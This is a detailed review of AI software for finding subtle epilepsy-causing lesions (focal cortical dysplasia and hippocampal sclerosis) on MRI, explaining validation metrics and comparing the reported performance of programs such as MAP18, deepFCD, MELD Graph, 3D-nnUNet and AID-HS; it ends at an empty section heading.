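# AI for epilepsy imaging in clinical practice: validation, regulation and clinician trust

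## Epilepsy surgery and the lesions that scans miss

Epilepsy is a disorder of recurring seizures that affects about 50 million people. In *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 30% of them have drug-resistant epilepsy, meaning that their seizures continue after adequate trials of at least two suitable medicines. Many of these people have focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, and some stop having seizures after a surgeon removes that part. Two common causes are focal cortical dysplasia (FCD), a small area of abnormally developed cortex, and hippocampal sclerosis (HS), scarring and cell loss in the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe. Both can be hard to see on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Conventional scans miss them in an estimated 30% to 50% of cases,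 according to Practical Neurology's *Machine Learning–Based Neuroimaging in Epilepsy* (2026). Since the mid-2000s, research groups have been writing software to find the lesions that radiologists overlook.

Three randomised trials support surgery. In the first, in 2001, 58% of adults who had part of a temporal lobe removed were free of seizures that impair awareness a year later, against 8% of those who stayed on medicines alone. A small American trial of early surgery found 11 of 15 patients seizure-free in the second year, against none of 23 who did not have surgery. In a trial in Indian children, the figures were 77% with surgery and 7% without. *Perils and progress in epilepsy surgery utilization* (Englot, 2026) cites these results alongside a widely cited and mainly American estimate that doctors refer fewer than 1% of people with drug-resistant epilepsy for surgical assessment, and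 that those who do reach a centre arrive more than 20 years after their seizures began. Children wait less, and a 2026 global survey, *Pediatric epilepsy surgery*, found a mean of 5.3 years of epilepsy before the operation.

### From referral to resection

Schuele, Busch and colleagues (2025), in *Seminars in epileptology*, describe a 24-year-old man who had had seizures since he was seven. By adulthood he had them monthly, usually while he was asleep. His head and eyes turned left, his left arm straightened while his right arm bent, and a convulsion followed. The International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE), the field's professional body, advises referral to a specialist centre as soon as two medicines have failed. Patients there go through phase 1, the tests that don't require an operation.

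Staff filmed this man's seizures while electrodes on his scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The first EEG change appeared over the right frontal region, eight to ten seconds before any outward sign. MRI showed an abnormal patch at the right superior frontal sulcus, a groove in the frontal lobe, and functional MRI showed that the area controlling his left hand was within a centimetre of it. Many centres also use positron emission tomography (PET), which shows where the brain takes up too little glucose between seizures. PET is good at identifying the affected side in temporal lobe epilepsy, but the underactive region usually extends well beyond the tissue that must be removed, so surgeons cannot use it to decide where to cut.

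The specialists involved review all of this at a conference. They want to locate the epileptogenic zone, the cortex whose removal will stop the seizures. No test measures it directly, so they infer it from how well the findings agree. In about two-thirds of surgical patients, the findings agree well enough to go straight to an operation. This man's lesion lay too close to the hand area for that, so the team chose stereoelectroencephalography (SEEG), which records from electrodes placed inside the brain. His seizures started at contacts within the lesion, and electrical stimulation there showed no essential movement function. Surgeons removed the lesion, the pathologist found FCD, and six years later the patient was still seizure-free.

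If the radiologist had missed the patch, the patient might never have reached the centre. *The impact of referring patients with drug-resistant focal epilepsy* (Mann, Rosenow and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which about half of the patients who turned down referral had a scan that a non-specialist practice had read as normal. Even if he had reached the centre, the case for SEEG would have been weaker, because a focal lesion on MRI is one predictor of whether SEEG will find a single starting point. The team would also have had less to guide where they placed the electrodes, which typically sample only 5% to 10% of the brain's volume. At experienced centres, about 20% of patients who undergo implantation cannot then have tissue removed (45% after implantation on both sides).

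The reverse happened with another of Schuele's patients, a 36-year-old woman whose scan was first read as showing no lesion. Software that compares a patient's cortex with a database of healthy brains then flagged a suspicious area. The team reclassified her scan, and an SEEG-guided resection confirmed FCD.

### What the lesions look like

Radiologists rely mainly on T1-weighted and FLAIR images. T1-weighted images show anatomy, with a sharp border between grey and white matter. FLAIR images suppress the signal from the fluid around the brain, which makes many lesions stand out as bright areas.

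FCD type II is the most recognisable form. Its cortical layers are disrupted and it contains misshapen neurons. Type IIb also contains large "balloon cells", which type IIa lacks. On T1-weighted images, the cortex looks thick and its lower border looks blurred. On FLAIR, the white matter underneath is often bright, and in most type IIb lesions a bright funnel called the transmantle sign tapers from the cortex towards the fluid-filled ventricle.

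In type I focal cortical dysplasia, the cells are normal and only their arrangement in layers or columns is wrong. *MRI of focal cortical dysplasia* (Urbach, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is hard to see because the density of cells does not change, so the cortex gives a normal signal. The scan may show a faint blurring caused by stray neurons in the white matter just below the cortex. *Not Your Everyday FCD*, a short radiology paper, adds that the white matter may be somewhat dark on T1-weighted images and moderately bright on FLAIR, and that the lobe is sometimes undersized. Fewer than 20% of type I lesions are bright on FLAIR, compared with 50% to 70% of type II, according to *Artificial intelligence for the detection of focal cortical dysplasia* (Walger, Adler and colleagues, 2023).

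It is unclear how often type I focal cortical dysplasia is invisible on scans. The radiology paper reports that it is invisible in up to 12% of patients, while Walger and colleagues write that most patients have no visible abnormality. Inconsistent diagnosis may explain some of the difference, since eight neuropathologists who classified the same 26 specimens blind agreed well only on type II.

Type III focal cortical dysplasia is type I dysplasia next to another lesion, which may be hippocampal sclerosis (HS), a tumour, a malformed blood vessel or damage from early life. The scan mostly shows the other lesion. *The Most Common Lesions Detected by Neuroimaging as Causes of Epilepsy* describes how HS on its own makes the hippocampus small, dark on T1-weighted images and bright on FLAIR, with its internal structure lost. Radiologists can fully judge that structure only on slices aligned with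 the hippocampus, which a general-purpose scan may not include.

Type I lesions are the hardest to see, but Urbach and colleagues report that radiologists most often overlook type II lesions, IIa more often than IIb, and above all small ones at the bottom of a sulcus. These are visible in principle, so software has a chance of detecting them.

### What "MRI-negative" means

Researchers use "MRI-negative" in at least four senses. In the loosest, one radiologist reported one scan as normal. Other studies require that a specialist found nothing on a scan made for epilepsy, or that a second look, informed by the EEG and other results, also found nothing. In the strictest sense, the scan contains no trace of the lesion, so neither a reader nor a program could find it. Walger and colleagues reserve "truly MRI-negative" for this last case. Urbach and colleagues call "MRI-negative" a misnomer because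 it covers both patients who have no lesion on MRI and patients whose lesion a reader overlooked.

The share of patients counted as MRI-negative depends heavily on the definition. Walger and colleagues tabulated 22 studies of FCD and found shares from 0% to 100%. One study of 150 patients supplied two of these values: all 150 were negative if a lesion had to be missed only once, but 70 (47%) were negative if it also had to be missed on re-examination with clinical information. *Imaging in the presurgical evaluation of epilepsy*, a German review from 2021, reports that MRI shows a relevant lesion in 17% to 91% of people with epilepsy, and attributes much of this range to the scanning protocol and the reader's experience. In 2019 the ILAE recommended a standard set of images, known as HARNESS, partly to narrow this range. A detection rate "in MRI-negative patients" is therefore hard to interpret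 unless the study also specifies who read the scans, which images they used, and what clinical information they had.

Mann and colleagues reviewed 132 people who had epilepsy surgery in Frankfurt. Radiologists without epilepsy expertise had found no lesion in 39 of the 124 whose earlier reports survived (31%). After assessment at the epilepsy centre, only 3 of the 132 (2.3%) still had no identified lesion. The comparison somewhat favours the centre, because its readers knew the rest of the work-up and often had better images. The study also included only people who had surgery, and patients are less likely to reach surgery if the centre finds no lesion.

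### Seizure freedom with and without a visible lesion

Surgery works better when there is a lesion to remove. *Multimodal prognostic features of seizure freedom in epilepsy surgery*, a 2022 review, cites a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 2,860 lesional and 697 non-lesional patients. The odds of seizure freedom were 2.5 times as high in the lesional group, and the probability was 1.4 times as high. These ratios would fit seizure-freedom rates of roughly 73% in the lesional group and 52% in the non-lesional group.

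Like "MRI-negative", "non-lesional" can mean different things. The same meta-analysis, which Téllez-Zenteno and colleagues published in 2010, used two definitions, one based on MRI and the other on the removed tissue. Among its non-lesional patients who had temporal lobe surgery, 51% became seizure-free under the MRI definition and 36% under the tissue definition, according to *Seizure outcomes of temporal lobe epilepsy surgery in patients with normal MRI*. Presumably the MRI figure is higher because some patients with normal scans had a lesion, which the surgeon removed without seeing it.

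Surgical results for MRI-negative patients vary widely. Walger and colleagues quote a long-term success rate of about 11% for those whose seizures start outside the temporal lobe. *Yield of non-invasive imaging in MRI-negative focal epilepsy* (Czarnetzki, Spinelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 23 of 33 patients operated on in Geneva (70%) were free of disabling seizures after at least two years, including 8 of the 13 whose seizures started outside the temporal lobe. Specialists had read these patients' scans, so the negative results were not easy oversights. But much of the harm from a negative scan falls on patients who never reach surgery. The 33 came from a group of 168 MRI-negative patients, and 28 of the 33 needed electrodes inside the skull before their operation.

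Finding a hidden lesion does not necessarily move a patient from the 52% group to the 73% group, because visible lesions are a favourable selection. Type IIb, the easiest FCD to see, also has better surgical results. However, about 65% of the Frankfurt patients whose lesions the first radiologist had missed were seizure-free after a year, not significantly different from the rest, and all seven Geneva patients whose tissue showed FCD type II did well. In both cases, a team had already judged the patients worth operating on.

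### Two jobs for software

Walger and colleagues separate two tasks. In "hypothesis formation", the scan looks normal but the clinical picture suggests FCD, and the software has to propose where to look. In "hypothesis refinement", someone already suspects a place, based on a doubtful patch on the scan or the EEG, and wants to know whether the tissue there is abnormal.

Different errors matter in the two tasks. For the first, a rough location is enough and the outline hardly matters, since a radiologist will go back and examine the spot, and a few false leads take only minutes each to check. For the second, the location is already given, so false marks elsewhere do little harm, but a wrong answer at the suspected spot could change a decision about electrodes or resection. Accurate outlines also matter more here.

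In practice the tasks overlap. A program marks five places, and the neurologist takes the one in the lobe suggested by the EEG as the hypothesis. This is sensible, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because with five marks scattered over the brain, one will fairly often fall in that lobe by chance.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Detection software marks connected regions, called clusters, as possible lesions. A hypothetical test might include 200 people, half of whom have one focal cortical dysplasia (FCD) each.

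| | Lesion present (100 people) | No lesion (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lesion marked | 70 | – |
| People with marks only elsewhere | 15 | 40 |
| People with no marks | 15 | 60 |
| Clusters on a lesion | 70 | 0 |
| Clusters elsewhere | 110 | 60 |

Sensitivity and specificity describe people:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{patients whose lesion is marked}}{\text{all patients with a lesion}}=\frac{70}{100}=70\%$$

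$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\text{people without a lesion and without marks}}{\text{all people without a lesion}}=\frac{60}{100}=60\%$$

Positive predictive value (PPV) starts from the marks and works back. It comes out very differently for people and for clusters:

$$\text{PPV}_{\text{patient}}=\frac{\text{flagged people who have a lesion}}{\text{all flagged people}}=\frac{85}{125}=68\%$$

$$\text{PPV}_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{\text{clusters on a lesion}}{\text{all clusters}}=\frac{70}{240}\approx 29\%$$

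The patient-level figure includes as successes the 15 people whose marks were all in the wrong place, although a surgeon would not consider them detected. Cluster-level sensitivity is the share of lesions found, which is again 70% here because each patient has one lesion. Specificity cannot be calculated for clusters because nobody can count the places where the software rightly marked nothing. Researchers instead report false clusters per person (1.1 in the lesional group here and 0.6 in the other).

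PPV also depends on how many of the people tested have an FCD. In a group of 200 people of whom only 20 have one, the same software would flag 17 of those 20 and 72 of the other 180, so the patient-level PPV would drop to 19% with sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

Most studies count a lesion as found if a cluster marked by the program overlaps it by even one voxel, the smallest unit of a three-dimensional image. Walger and colleagues ran three programs on two patients with proven focal cortical dysplasia. All three programs found both lesions by this standard, but the regions they marked differed greatly in size and in how much of the lesion they covered.

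### What counts as the truth

All of these figures depend on knowing where the lesion is. Most studies use an outline that an expert has drawn on the scan. The expert can draw it before surgery, but only if they can see the lesion. For MRI-negative patients, the expert usually has to draw it after surgery, using the postoperative scan and the pathologist's report, and the edges remain a matter of judgement.

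Tissue examined under the microscope is the usual gold standard. According to Practical Neurology, only about half of patients with FCD have surgery, and type I is under-represented among them, so studies that require tissue are biased towards lesions that are easier to see. Pathologists can also miss lesions. Urbach and colleagues describe a man of 24 with two suspect areas in the right cingulate gyrus, one visible on FLAIR and the other found only with software. After the first operation, the pathologist diagnosed FCD IIb in the visible area and no FCD in the other. His seizures continued, so surgeons extended the resection at the second area, and the tissue then showed FCD IIa. A study that used only the results of the first operation would have counted the software's finding as a false positive.

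Some researchers judge a test by the result of surgery instead. Czarnetzki and colleagues treated a test as concordant if more than 80% of the area it marked was inside the removed tissue, and then checked whether disabling seizures had stopped. This comes closest to measuring what patients care about, but the result depends on the surgery as well as the test's accuracy. If the surgeon has to leave part of a correctly marked lesion because it borders speech cortex, and seizures continue, the mark counts against the test. A large temporal lobe resection can also stop the seizures when the test marked the wrong spot within the removed tissue, and the mark then counts in the test's favor.

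Unlike the other standards, SEEG checks function. A visible lesion may not be the one causing the seizures, and Zhao and colleagues hold that imaging alone never establishes that it is. But the electrodes record only where surgeons place them, and seizures that seem to begin at one site may have spread there from another.

Most studies measure specificity in healthy volunteers, but hospitals don't run this software on them. The relevant comparison group is patients whose epilepsy has another cause. These patients often have scars, earlier operations or recent seizures, and a run of seizures can leave bright patches on FLAIR that look like FCD.

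## How the detection algorithms work and what their developers reported

The cortex is normally thicker in the frontal lobe than in the occipital lobe, and thicker in a three-year-old than in a 60-year-old. A program that searches for thickened cortex therefore has to compare each measurement with what is normal for that place and that person. Programs for finding FCD differ mainly in where they get these normal values and in how much of the brain they analyze at once. The oldest analyze one point at a time, while the newest analyze a whole hemisphere or a large block of the image. By their developers' own figures, the newer designs raise far fewer false alarms than the older ones but don't find many more lesions.

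### Comparing each voxel with healthy brains

The Morphometric Analysis Program (MAP) dates from 2005, according to *Detecting Cortical Thickness Changes in Epileptogenic Lesions Using Machine Learning*, and several epilepsy centres use it routinely before surgery. It needs only a T1-weighted scan. Czarnetzki and colleagues, who used the 2018 version in Geneva, describe the steps. Software sorts the image into grey matter, white matter and fluid, and warps the brain to fit a standard template, so that a given coordinate refers to the same anatomical spot in everyone. MAP then computes three maps. The extension map highlights grey matter that reaches unusually deep into the white matter, the thickness map highlights thick cortex, and the junction map highlights a blurred border between the two tissues. Each voxel in a map holds a z-score:

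$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of healthy people's values at the same location. A combined map keeps the highest of the three scores at each voxel, and a reader checks the bright spots against the original scan.

Bright spots will always appear in the maps, because a brain image has more than a million voxels and, in a normal distribution, about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. MAP18 uses a small artificial neural network to help sort them. The network is a chain of weighted sums whose weights a computer adjusts until the output matches examples that experts have marked. For each voxel, it takes the T1-weighted signal and the values in the maps and returns a probability of FCD. In *"Within a minute" detection of focal cortical dysplasia*, Urbach, Heers and colleagues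 (2021) used a network of this kind on 40 consecutive patients whose scans had seemed normal and on 32 healthy controls. Their software then reversed the warping so that the probabilities appeared on the patient's own anatomy.

### Classifying small blocks of tissue

deepFCD does without hand-designed maps. It is a convolutional neural network, which learns small filters, slides them across the image and builds complex patterns out of simple ones. Its developers, Gill, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter Validation of a Deep Learning Detection Algorithm for Focal Cortical Dysplasia*, gave it T1-weighted and FLAIR images cut into cubes of 16 voxels a side, and trained it to label each cube as lesional or not.

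The *Supplement* (2021) that accompanies their data reports that they took up to 1,000 cubes from each lesion and an equal number from elsewhere in the same brain, 282,736 in all. Half of the examples therefore came from lesions, although lesions occupy a tiny fraction of a real brain. A network trained on that mixture will tend to overestimate how common lesions are unless the developers correct for it.

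deepFCD also estimates its own uncertainty. An ordinary network gives one answer per cube. A Bayesian network treats its weights as uncertain, which produces a spread of answers, and a narrow spread counts as high confidence. The program uses this to rank its clusters.

Gill and colleagues studied 148 patients from nine centres, all with FCD confirmed by tissue examination. They trained the network on eight centres, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each centre had been the test centre. This is a harder test than splitting patients at random, because the test centre contributes nothing to the training. The network marked 137 of the 148 lesions (93%). About half of the patients had scans that radiologists first read as normal, and in this group it marked 85% of lesions. In a separate group it marked 19 of 23 lesions.

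The algorithm also marked an average of six places per patient where there was no lesion. In total, roughly 890 clusters were false and 137 were true, so about 13% were correct. Ranking the clusters by confidence helps somewhat, since the lesion ranked first in half of the patients and was among the highest-confidence clusters in 73%.

The reported specificity of 89% is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract gives it for 42 healthy volunteers and 89 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, while the *Supplement* gives the same percentage for 38 volunteers and 63 patients. The figure also seems high, because a program that marks six healthy places in the average patient ought to mark at least one in most people without an FCD. In *Detection of focal cortical dysplasia*, Kersting, Walger and colleagues (2025) ran deepFCD on 85 healthy controls, and it marked something in every one. Perhaps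 Gill and colleagues counted only high-confidence clusters in their controls.

### Judging points on the cortical surface

The Multicentre Epilepsy Lesion Detection (MELD) Project treats the cortex as a folded sheet. FreeSurfer, a free program, finds the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex and covers them with a mesh of points, or vertices. This surface method keeps points on facing walls of a sulcus separate, since they may be millimetres apart in the image but far apart on the sheet. However, the reconstruction takes hours and sometimes fails.

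*Interpretable surface-based detection of focal cortical dysplasias* (Spitzer, Ripart and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's first classifier, which used 11 measurements at each vertex. Five come from the T1-weighted scan: cortical thickness, the contrast between grey and white matter, the depth of the sulcus and two kinds of curvature. The other six are FLAIR brightness at different depths, for patients who had a FLAIR scan. Each hospital computed the measurements itself and sent only anonymised tables, which made it much easier to pool data from 22 centres.

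Much of the work lies in preparing these numbers. A statistical method called ComBat first removes systematic differences between scanners while trying to preserve the effects of age, sex and disease. The software then makes three comparisons:

- It rescales each measurement against the rest of the same person's cortex, which removes most of the effect of age.
- It subtracts the value at the mirror-image point in the other hemisphere, much as a radiologist compares the two sides by eye.
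- It computes a z-score against healthy controls at the same vertex, because normal cortex varies from region to region.

In the training group, these comparisons raised the share of lesions found from 54% to 65%, and specificity from 17% to 44%.

The classifier is small, with two hidden layers of 40 and 10 units. For each vertex, it takes 33 numbers (the 11 measurements in three versions) and returns a score, without using the scores of neighbouring vertices. The software then joins adjacent high-scoring vertices into clusters and discards any smaller than about half a square centimetre.

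Spitzer and colleagues collected data from 618 patients and 397 controls. Unlike the developers of MAP18 and deepFCD, they included type I lesions. They kept two hospitals for a separate test and randomly split the remaining participants into a training half and a test half. In the test half, a cluster overlapped the expert's outline in 154 of 260 patients (59%). Including clusters within 20 mm of the outline raised the total to 174 (67%), the figure that later papers usually quote.

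The wider margin is reasonable because experts disagree about where a lesion's edges are. When three neuroradiologists outlined the same ten lesions, any two of them agreed on only 42% of the area on average. With a 20 mm border, agreement rose to 82%. But 20 mm is a large distance on the cortex, so a mark on the next fold can count as a hit.

Across the whole cohort, the program found 77% of type IIb lesions, 65% of type IIa and 50% of type I. It found 56% of lesions whose measurements looked just like healthy cortex, compared with 96% and 83% in two groups with clearer abnormalities. False alarms were its main weakness, as only 54% of controls had no marks and the typical patient had two clusters. At one of the two separate hospitals, it found 16 of 17 lesions but left only 3 of 18 controls unmarked. At the other, it found 10 of 16 lesions.

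### Taking in the whole hemisphere

The project's second design, MELD Graph, can compare suspicious spots with one another, unlike a program that scores each vertex separately. In *Robust and Generalisable Segmentation of Subtle Epilepsy-causing Lesions*, Spitzer, Ripart and colleagues (2023) started from the U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in medical images. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages to pick up broad patterns, then enlarges it to place them precisely.

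Ordinary U-Nets need a rectangular grid, and the cortex doesn't have one. The developers therefore projected each hemisphere onto a sphere made of triangles, in seven versions from coarse to fine. Version $i$ has

$$V_i = 10\cdot 4^{\,i}+2$$

vertices, which gives 42 for the coarsest and 163,842 for the finest. At every level, a filter combines each vertex with its six neighbours, taken in a spiral so that the same filter works anywhere on the sphere. In the finest mesh the neighbours are very close together. In the coarsest, seven vertices cover a sixth of the hemisphere. The network handles the two hemispheres separately, but the left–right differences among its inputs bring in some information about the other side.

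During training, the network also learns two extra tasks. One is to decide whether a hemisphere contains a lesion at all. The correct answer to that question is usually known even when the expert's outline is poor, so the task makes the network less dependent on the outlines. The other is to estimate how far each vertex lies from the lesion. In slightly simplified notation, the training penalises errors by

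$$L_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|d_i-\hat d_i|}{d_i+1}$$

where $d_i$ is the true distance along the surface, $\hat d_i$ is the network's estimate and $n$ is the number of vertices. Dividing by $d_i+1$ makes the network care less about whether a remote vertex is very far or extremely far away. A false mark in a remote region still costs a lot, because it implies a distance near zero.

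To see what each change contributed, the developers set every version to find 67% of lesions and compared specificity. The older per-vertex classifier reached 49%, the graph network alone 64%, and the graph network with both extra tasks 71%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the network information about the area around each vertex. The developers also trained the full version on smaller groups and found almost no improvement beyond about 220 people. More patients of the same kind would probably not help much, at least with these measurements and outlines.

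Ripart, Spitzer and colleagues published the main clinical paper, *Detection of epileptogenic focal cortical dysplasia using graph neural networks*, in 2025. They collected scans of 703 patients and 482 controls from 23 centres and excluded 57 people, mostly because the lesion outline was missing. They trained the network on 278 patients and 180 controls from 20 of the centres and tested it on another 260 patients and 193 controls from the same 20. The other three centres supplied an independent group of 116 patients and 101 controls.

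| | 2022 classifier | MELD Graph |
|---|---|---|
| **Test set** | | |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 70% |
| Specificity | 54% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 39% | 67% |
| **Independent centres** | | |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 72% |
| Specificity | 47% | 56% |
| PPV | 46% | 76% |

MELD Graph improved the PPV but hardly changed sensitivity, which was slightly lower than the older classifier's at the independent centres. The percentages imply that MELD Graph made about 90 false marks in the 260 test patients, compared with about 270 for the older classifier. The MELD Project's web page for users, *Graph based FCD lesion segmentation*, describes this as zero false positives on average. The median is zero, but the mean is about one false mark for every three patients. The page also incorrectly calls the PPV "accuracy".

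Ripart and colleagues calculated this cluster-level PPV only in patients who had an FCD, so it would be lower in a clinic. The program marked at least one cluster in 40% of the test controls. If it marked people without an FCD equally often in a clinic where half of those scanned had one, the PPV would fall from 67% to at most 48%. If only one person in five had an FCD, it would fall to about 26%.

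The independent results also depended on harmonisation, which requires scans of at least 20 people from the same machine. Without it, sensitivity at the three new centres was almost the same (70%), but specificity dropped from 56% to 39%. The lower specificity applies when a hospital wants to analyse a single patient.

Ripart and colleagues also tried training the network only on tissue-confirmed lesions that a radiologist had missed, reasoning that this might make it better at detecting hard cases. The network's positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 72% to 58%. Either training on obvious lesions helps the network detect subtle ones, or the reduced training group was too small.

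### Which patients lie behind the 64%

The most widely reported result was that MELD Graph had detected 64% of the brain abnormalities that radiologists had missed. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder's news service, reported this figure, and much the same claim appears in the paper's own summary. The 64% is 51 of 80 patients in the test set. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 53% to 73%.

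All 80 patients had a scan that someone had reported as normal at some point in their care. This is the loosest definition of "MRI-negative", and the paper gives no separate figure for lesions that specialists had missed. In three patients from the study, however, the program marked lesions that five expert readers had failed to find, with confidence scores of only 7% to 45%.

All 80 also had a known FCD, because the study required either a radiologist's diagnosis of FCD or confirmation in tissue. It excluded patients whose lesion nobody ever found and patients with a normal scan and no FCD. So the figure does not mean that a clinic running the program on its MRI-negative patients would find a lesion in 64% of them.

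MELD Graph found a similar share of such lesions to the per-vertex classifier, which in 2022 had found 112 of 178 (63%) across the training and test groups. The improvement was that MELD Graph produced far fewer false marks.

### Outlining lesions directly in the image

Kersting and colleagues, based mainly in Bonn, chose a simpler method. They used nnU-Net, a popular package that configures a U-Net to suit the images it receives, and left its settings almost unchanged. Their 3D-nnUNet takes aligned T1-weighted and FLAIR images in blocks of 112 × 112 × 192 voxels, nearly 600 times the volume of deepFCD's cubes, and doesn't require surface reconstruction. Processing a scan takes about six minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for MAP18, two hours for deepFCD and seven to nine hours for the 2022 MELD classifier.

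The developers trained the algorithm on 118 patients from Bonn and tested it on 126 others, 28 from Bonn and the rest from Berlin, Frankfurt and Zurich. It found 69 lesions (55%) and marked nothing in 73 of 85 healthy controls (86%). Of the 110 clusters it marked in patients, 69 were correct (63%). It marked nothing in 27 patients.

Their rule for a hit was stricter than MELD's. They drew the smallest possible box around the cluster and another around the expert's outline, then measured how well the two boxes matched with the Dice coefficient:

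$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The overlap score is 0 if boxes $A$ and $B$ do not touch and 1 if they coincide. A detection counted as a hit if its score was above 0.22, a threshold that an earlier study had set to match the performance of human experts. The same program found 64% of lesions under a different rule, which required only that the centre of the cluster fall inside the outline.

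The group also used data from the same patients to train two networks that processed the brain in flat or thick slices. Each found only 16 of the 126 lesions (13%). Because the training data were the same, this is fairly good evidence that a network needs three-dimensional input to detect the lesions, although the designs also differed in other ways.

Detection also depends on which images the algorithm uses. Ghosh, Phamnguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MRI Representations for Deep Learning-Based Focal Cortical Dysplasia Segmentation*, trained nnU-Net on different inputs from the same 85 patients. It missed 51% of the lesions with T1-weighted images alone, 28% with FLAIR alone, and 33% with both. Adding T1-weighted images to FLAIR reduced the share of the 25 controls with false marks from 20% to 12%, a difference of two people. MELD Graph seems to depend less on FLAIR, probably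 because most of its surface measurements describe shape. It found 67% of lesions in patients with only a T1-weighted scan and 73% in those with both.

The developers' results look like this side by side, with the false clusters for the last three programs worked out from the published totals or percentages:

| Program | Patients tested | What counted as a hit | Lesions found | Controls with no marks | False clusters per patient |
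|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepFCD | 148, each centre tested in turn | Match with expert's outline | 93% | 89% | 6 |
| MELD, 2022 | 260, from the training centres | Within 20 mm of outline | 67% | 54% | 1.0 |
| MELD Graph | 116, from three new centres | Within 20 mm of outline | 72% | 56% | 0.2 |
| 3D-nnUNet | 126, mostly from new centres | Boxes overlap sufficiently | 55% | 86% | 0.3 |

The "lesions found" column is not a fair way to rank the programs. Each program produces a continuous score, and its developers chose the cut-off for marking an area as a lesion. A lower cut-off finds more lesions but raises more false alarms. deepFCD's developers also tested it only on lesions with tissue confirmation, which makes a large difference to the result. In its own test set, MELD Graph found 82% of the lesions in patients who had tissue confirmation and no seizures after surgery, but only 56%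 where no tissue diagnosis was available. Some of the "lesions" missed in the second group may be errors in the outline, or may not be FCD at all.

Results for the rarer types come from very few patients. MELD Graph found 11 of 13 type I lesions (85%), apparently a big improvement on the 2022 classifier's 50%, but two more misses would have lowered its rate to 69%. Kersting and colleagues had only two type I patients in the groups from which they drew their test set.

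### Hippocampal sclerosis

HS is easier to detect because it is always in the hippocampus. The program only has to identify whether the left hippocampus, the right or neither is scarred. Ripart, DeKraker and colleagues built a program called AID-HS for this purpose and described it in *Automated and Interpretable Detection of Hippocampal Sclerosis in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (2024). It uses a T1-weighted scan and the patient's age and sex. A tool called HippUnfold outlines each hippocampus and unfolds it into a flat sheet. AID-HS then records each hippocampus's volume and its average thickness, folding and curvature.

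AID-HS compares these numbers with two standards. The first is a set of growth charts built from 121 healthy people, which work like the height charts used for children. In 90% of patients with HS, the affected hippocampus was smaller than the 5th percentile for age and sex. The other standard is the patient's own opposite side. For each measurement, with $L$ and $R$ the left and right values, the program calculates

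$$A=\frac{2(L-R)}{L+R}$$

and converts the result to a z-score, since healthy hippocampi also differ slightly. A logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, turns the asymmetries into three probabilities: left HS, right HS and no HS. The growth charts don't enter this calculation. They appear in the report for the doctor to read.

The main test used 152 patients with tissue-confirmed HS on one side, from four centres, with each centre held out in turn. AID-HS detected HS in 137 of them (90%) and picked the correct side in 148 (97%). It correctly found no HS in 94% of the controls. The controls included 90 patients with FCD, and it correctly found no HS in 92% of these, so it can tell HS from at least one other cause of epilepsy. The results were almost identical on 3-tesla scans from other centres. Among 24 patients whose scans had been read as normal, it detected HS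 in 19 and picked the correct side in 22.

The program can pick the correct side more often than it detects the disease because the developers judged side by comparing only the left and right probabilities, even when "no HS" had the highest probability of the three. One patient with left HS received 54.5% for no HS, 45.4% for left and 0.1% for right, which counts as a miss for detection and a success for side. The side result is useful only if the doctor already has good reason to suspect HS.

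Because the classifier relies on asymmetry, it can miss scarring on both sides. The developers had only two such patients, too few to train on. In each, the growth charts and measurements in the report showed that both hippocampi were abnormal.

The detailed shape measurements add little to plain volume. A classifier that used only the volumes of the two hippocampi, with the same corrections, sorted 330 of 363 people correctly into HS or no HS, compared with 336 for AID-HS. *MRI derived hippocampal asymmetry identifies hippocampal sclerosis in epilepsy surgical specimens*, from 2026, also found that a simple volume asymmetry separates patients with HS from others very well. The asymmetry correctly ranks a randomly chosen patient with left HS and a randomly chosen person without it 95% of the time, and 96% of the time for right HS.

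In *Automatic detection of hippocampal sclerosis in patients with epilepsy*, Belke, Zahnert and colleagues (2025) combined the volumes of the hippocampus's subregions with their brightness on FLAIR. They trained their classifier on 72 people in Marburg, and it was right in 95% and 89% of cases in two outside groups. Adding FLAIR improved the results in both groups. After retraining the classifier on the outside groups, they compared it with AID-HS on the Marburg patients and found no significant difference, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a group of that size.

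### Adding PET, and looking for other lesions

None of these programs uses PET. A small dysplasia at the bottom of a sulcus may barely change the shape of the cortex but still take up too little glucose, which PET can show. A spot that is abnormal on both scans is therefore more convincing than one that is abnormal only on MRI. Emma Macdonald-Laurs, Aaron Warren and colleagues at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne combined MELD with PET to look for such lesions and published their work in *Epilepsia* in 2025.

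In the 2026 talk *Neural Networks for Detection of Subtle Epilepsy Lesions in MRI*, Ripart describes one of their patients, a 14-year-old girl whose three MRI scans had been negative. MELD and PET together pointed to a bottom-of-sulcus dysplasia in the right frontal lobe. Surgeons removed it, the tissue showed FCD type IIa, and six months later she was free of seizures and off medication. A single successful case can't establish a detection rate, and six months is a short follow-up.

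The talk also describes MELD Find, a model for several kinds of lesion. A doctor looking at an apparently normal scan doesn't know whether the patient has FCD, HS, a small tumour or something else, and a program that detects only FCD cannot identify the others. MELD Find returns to the image volume and uses nnU-Net to outline whatever lesion is present. For this work, the project has gathered scans from 39 centres, covering 3,909 people aged from infancy to 69. Ripart reports a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 90%, which would mean far fewer false alarms in healthy people than MELD Graph produces. However, those figures date from a 2024 conference paper and may be based on an earlier, smaller collection of scans. The sensitivity figure also covers everything from large, obvious lesions to the faintest dysplasia, so it cannot be compared directly with MELD Graph's 70% for FCD alone.

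## Four views on when these tools should enter patient care

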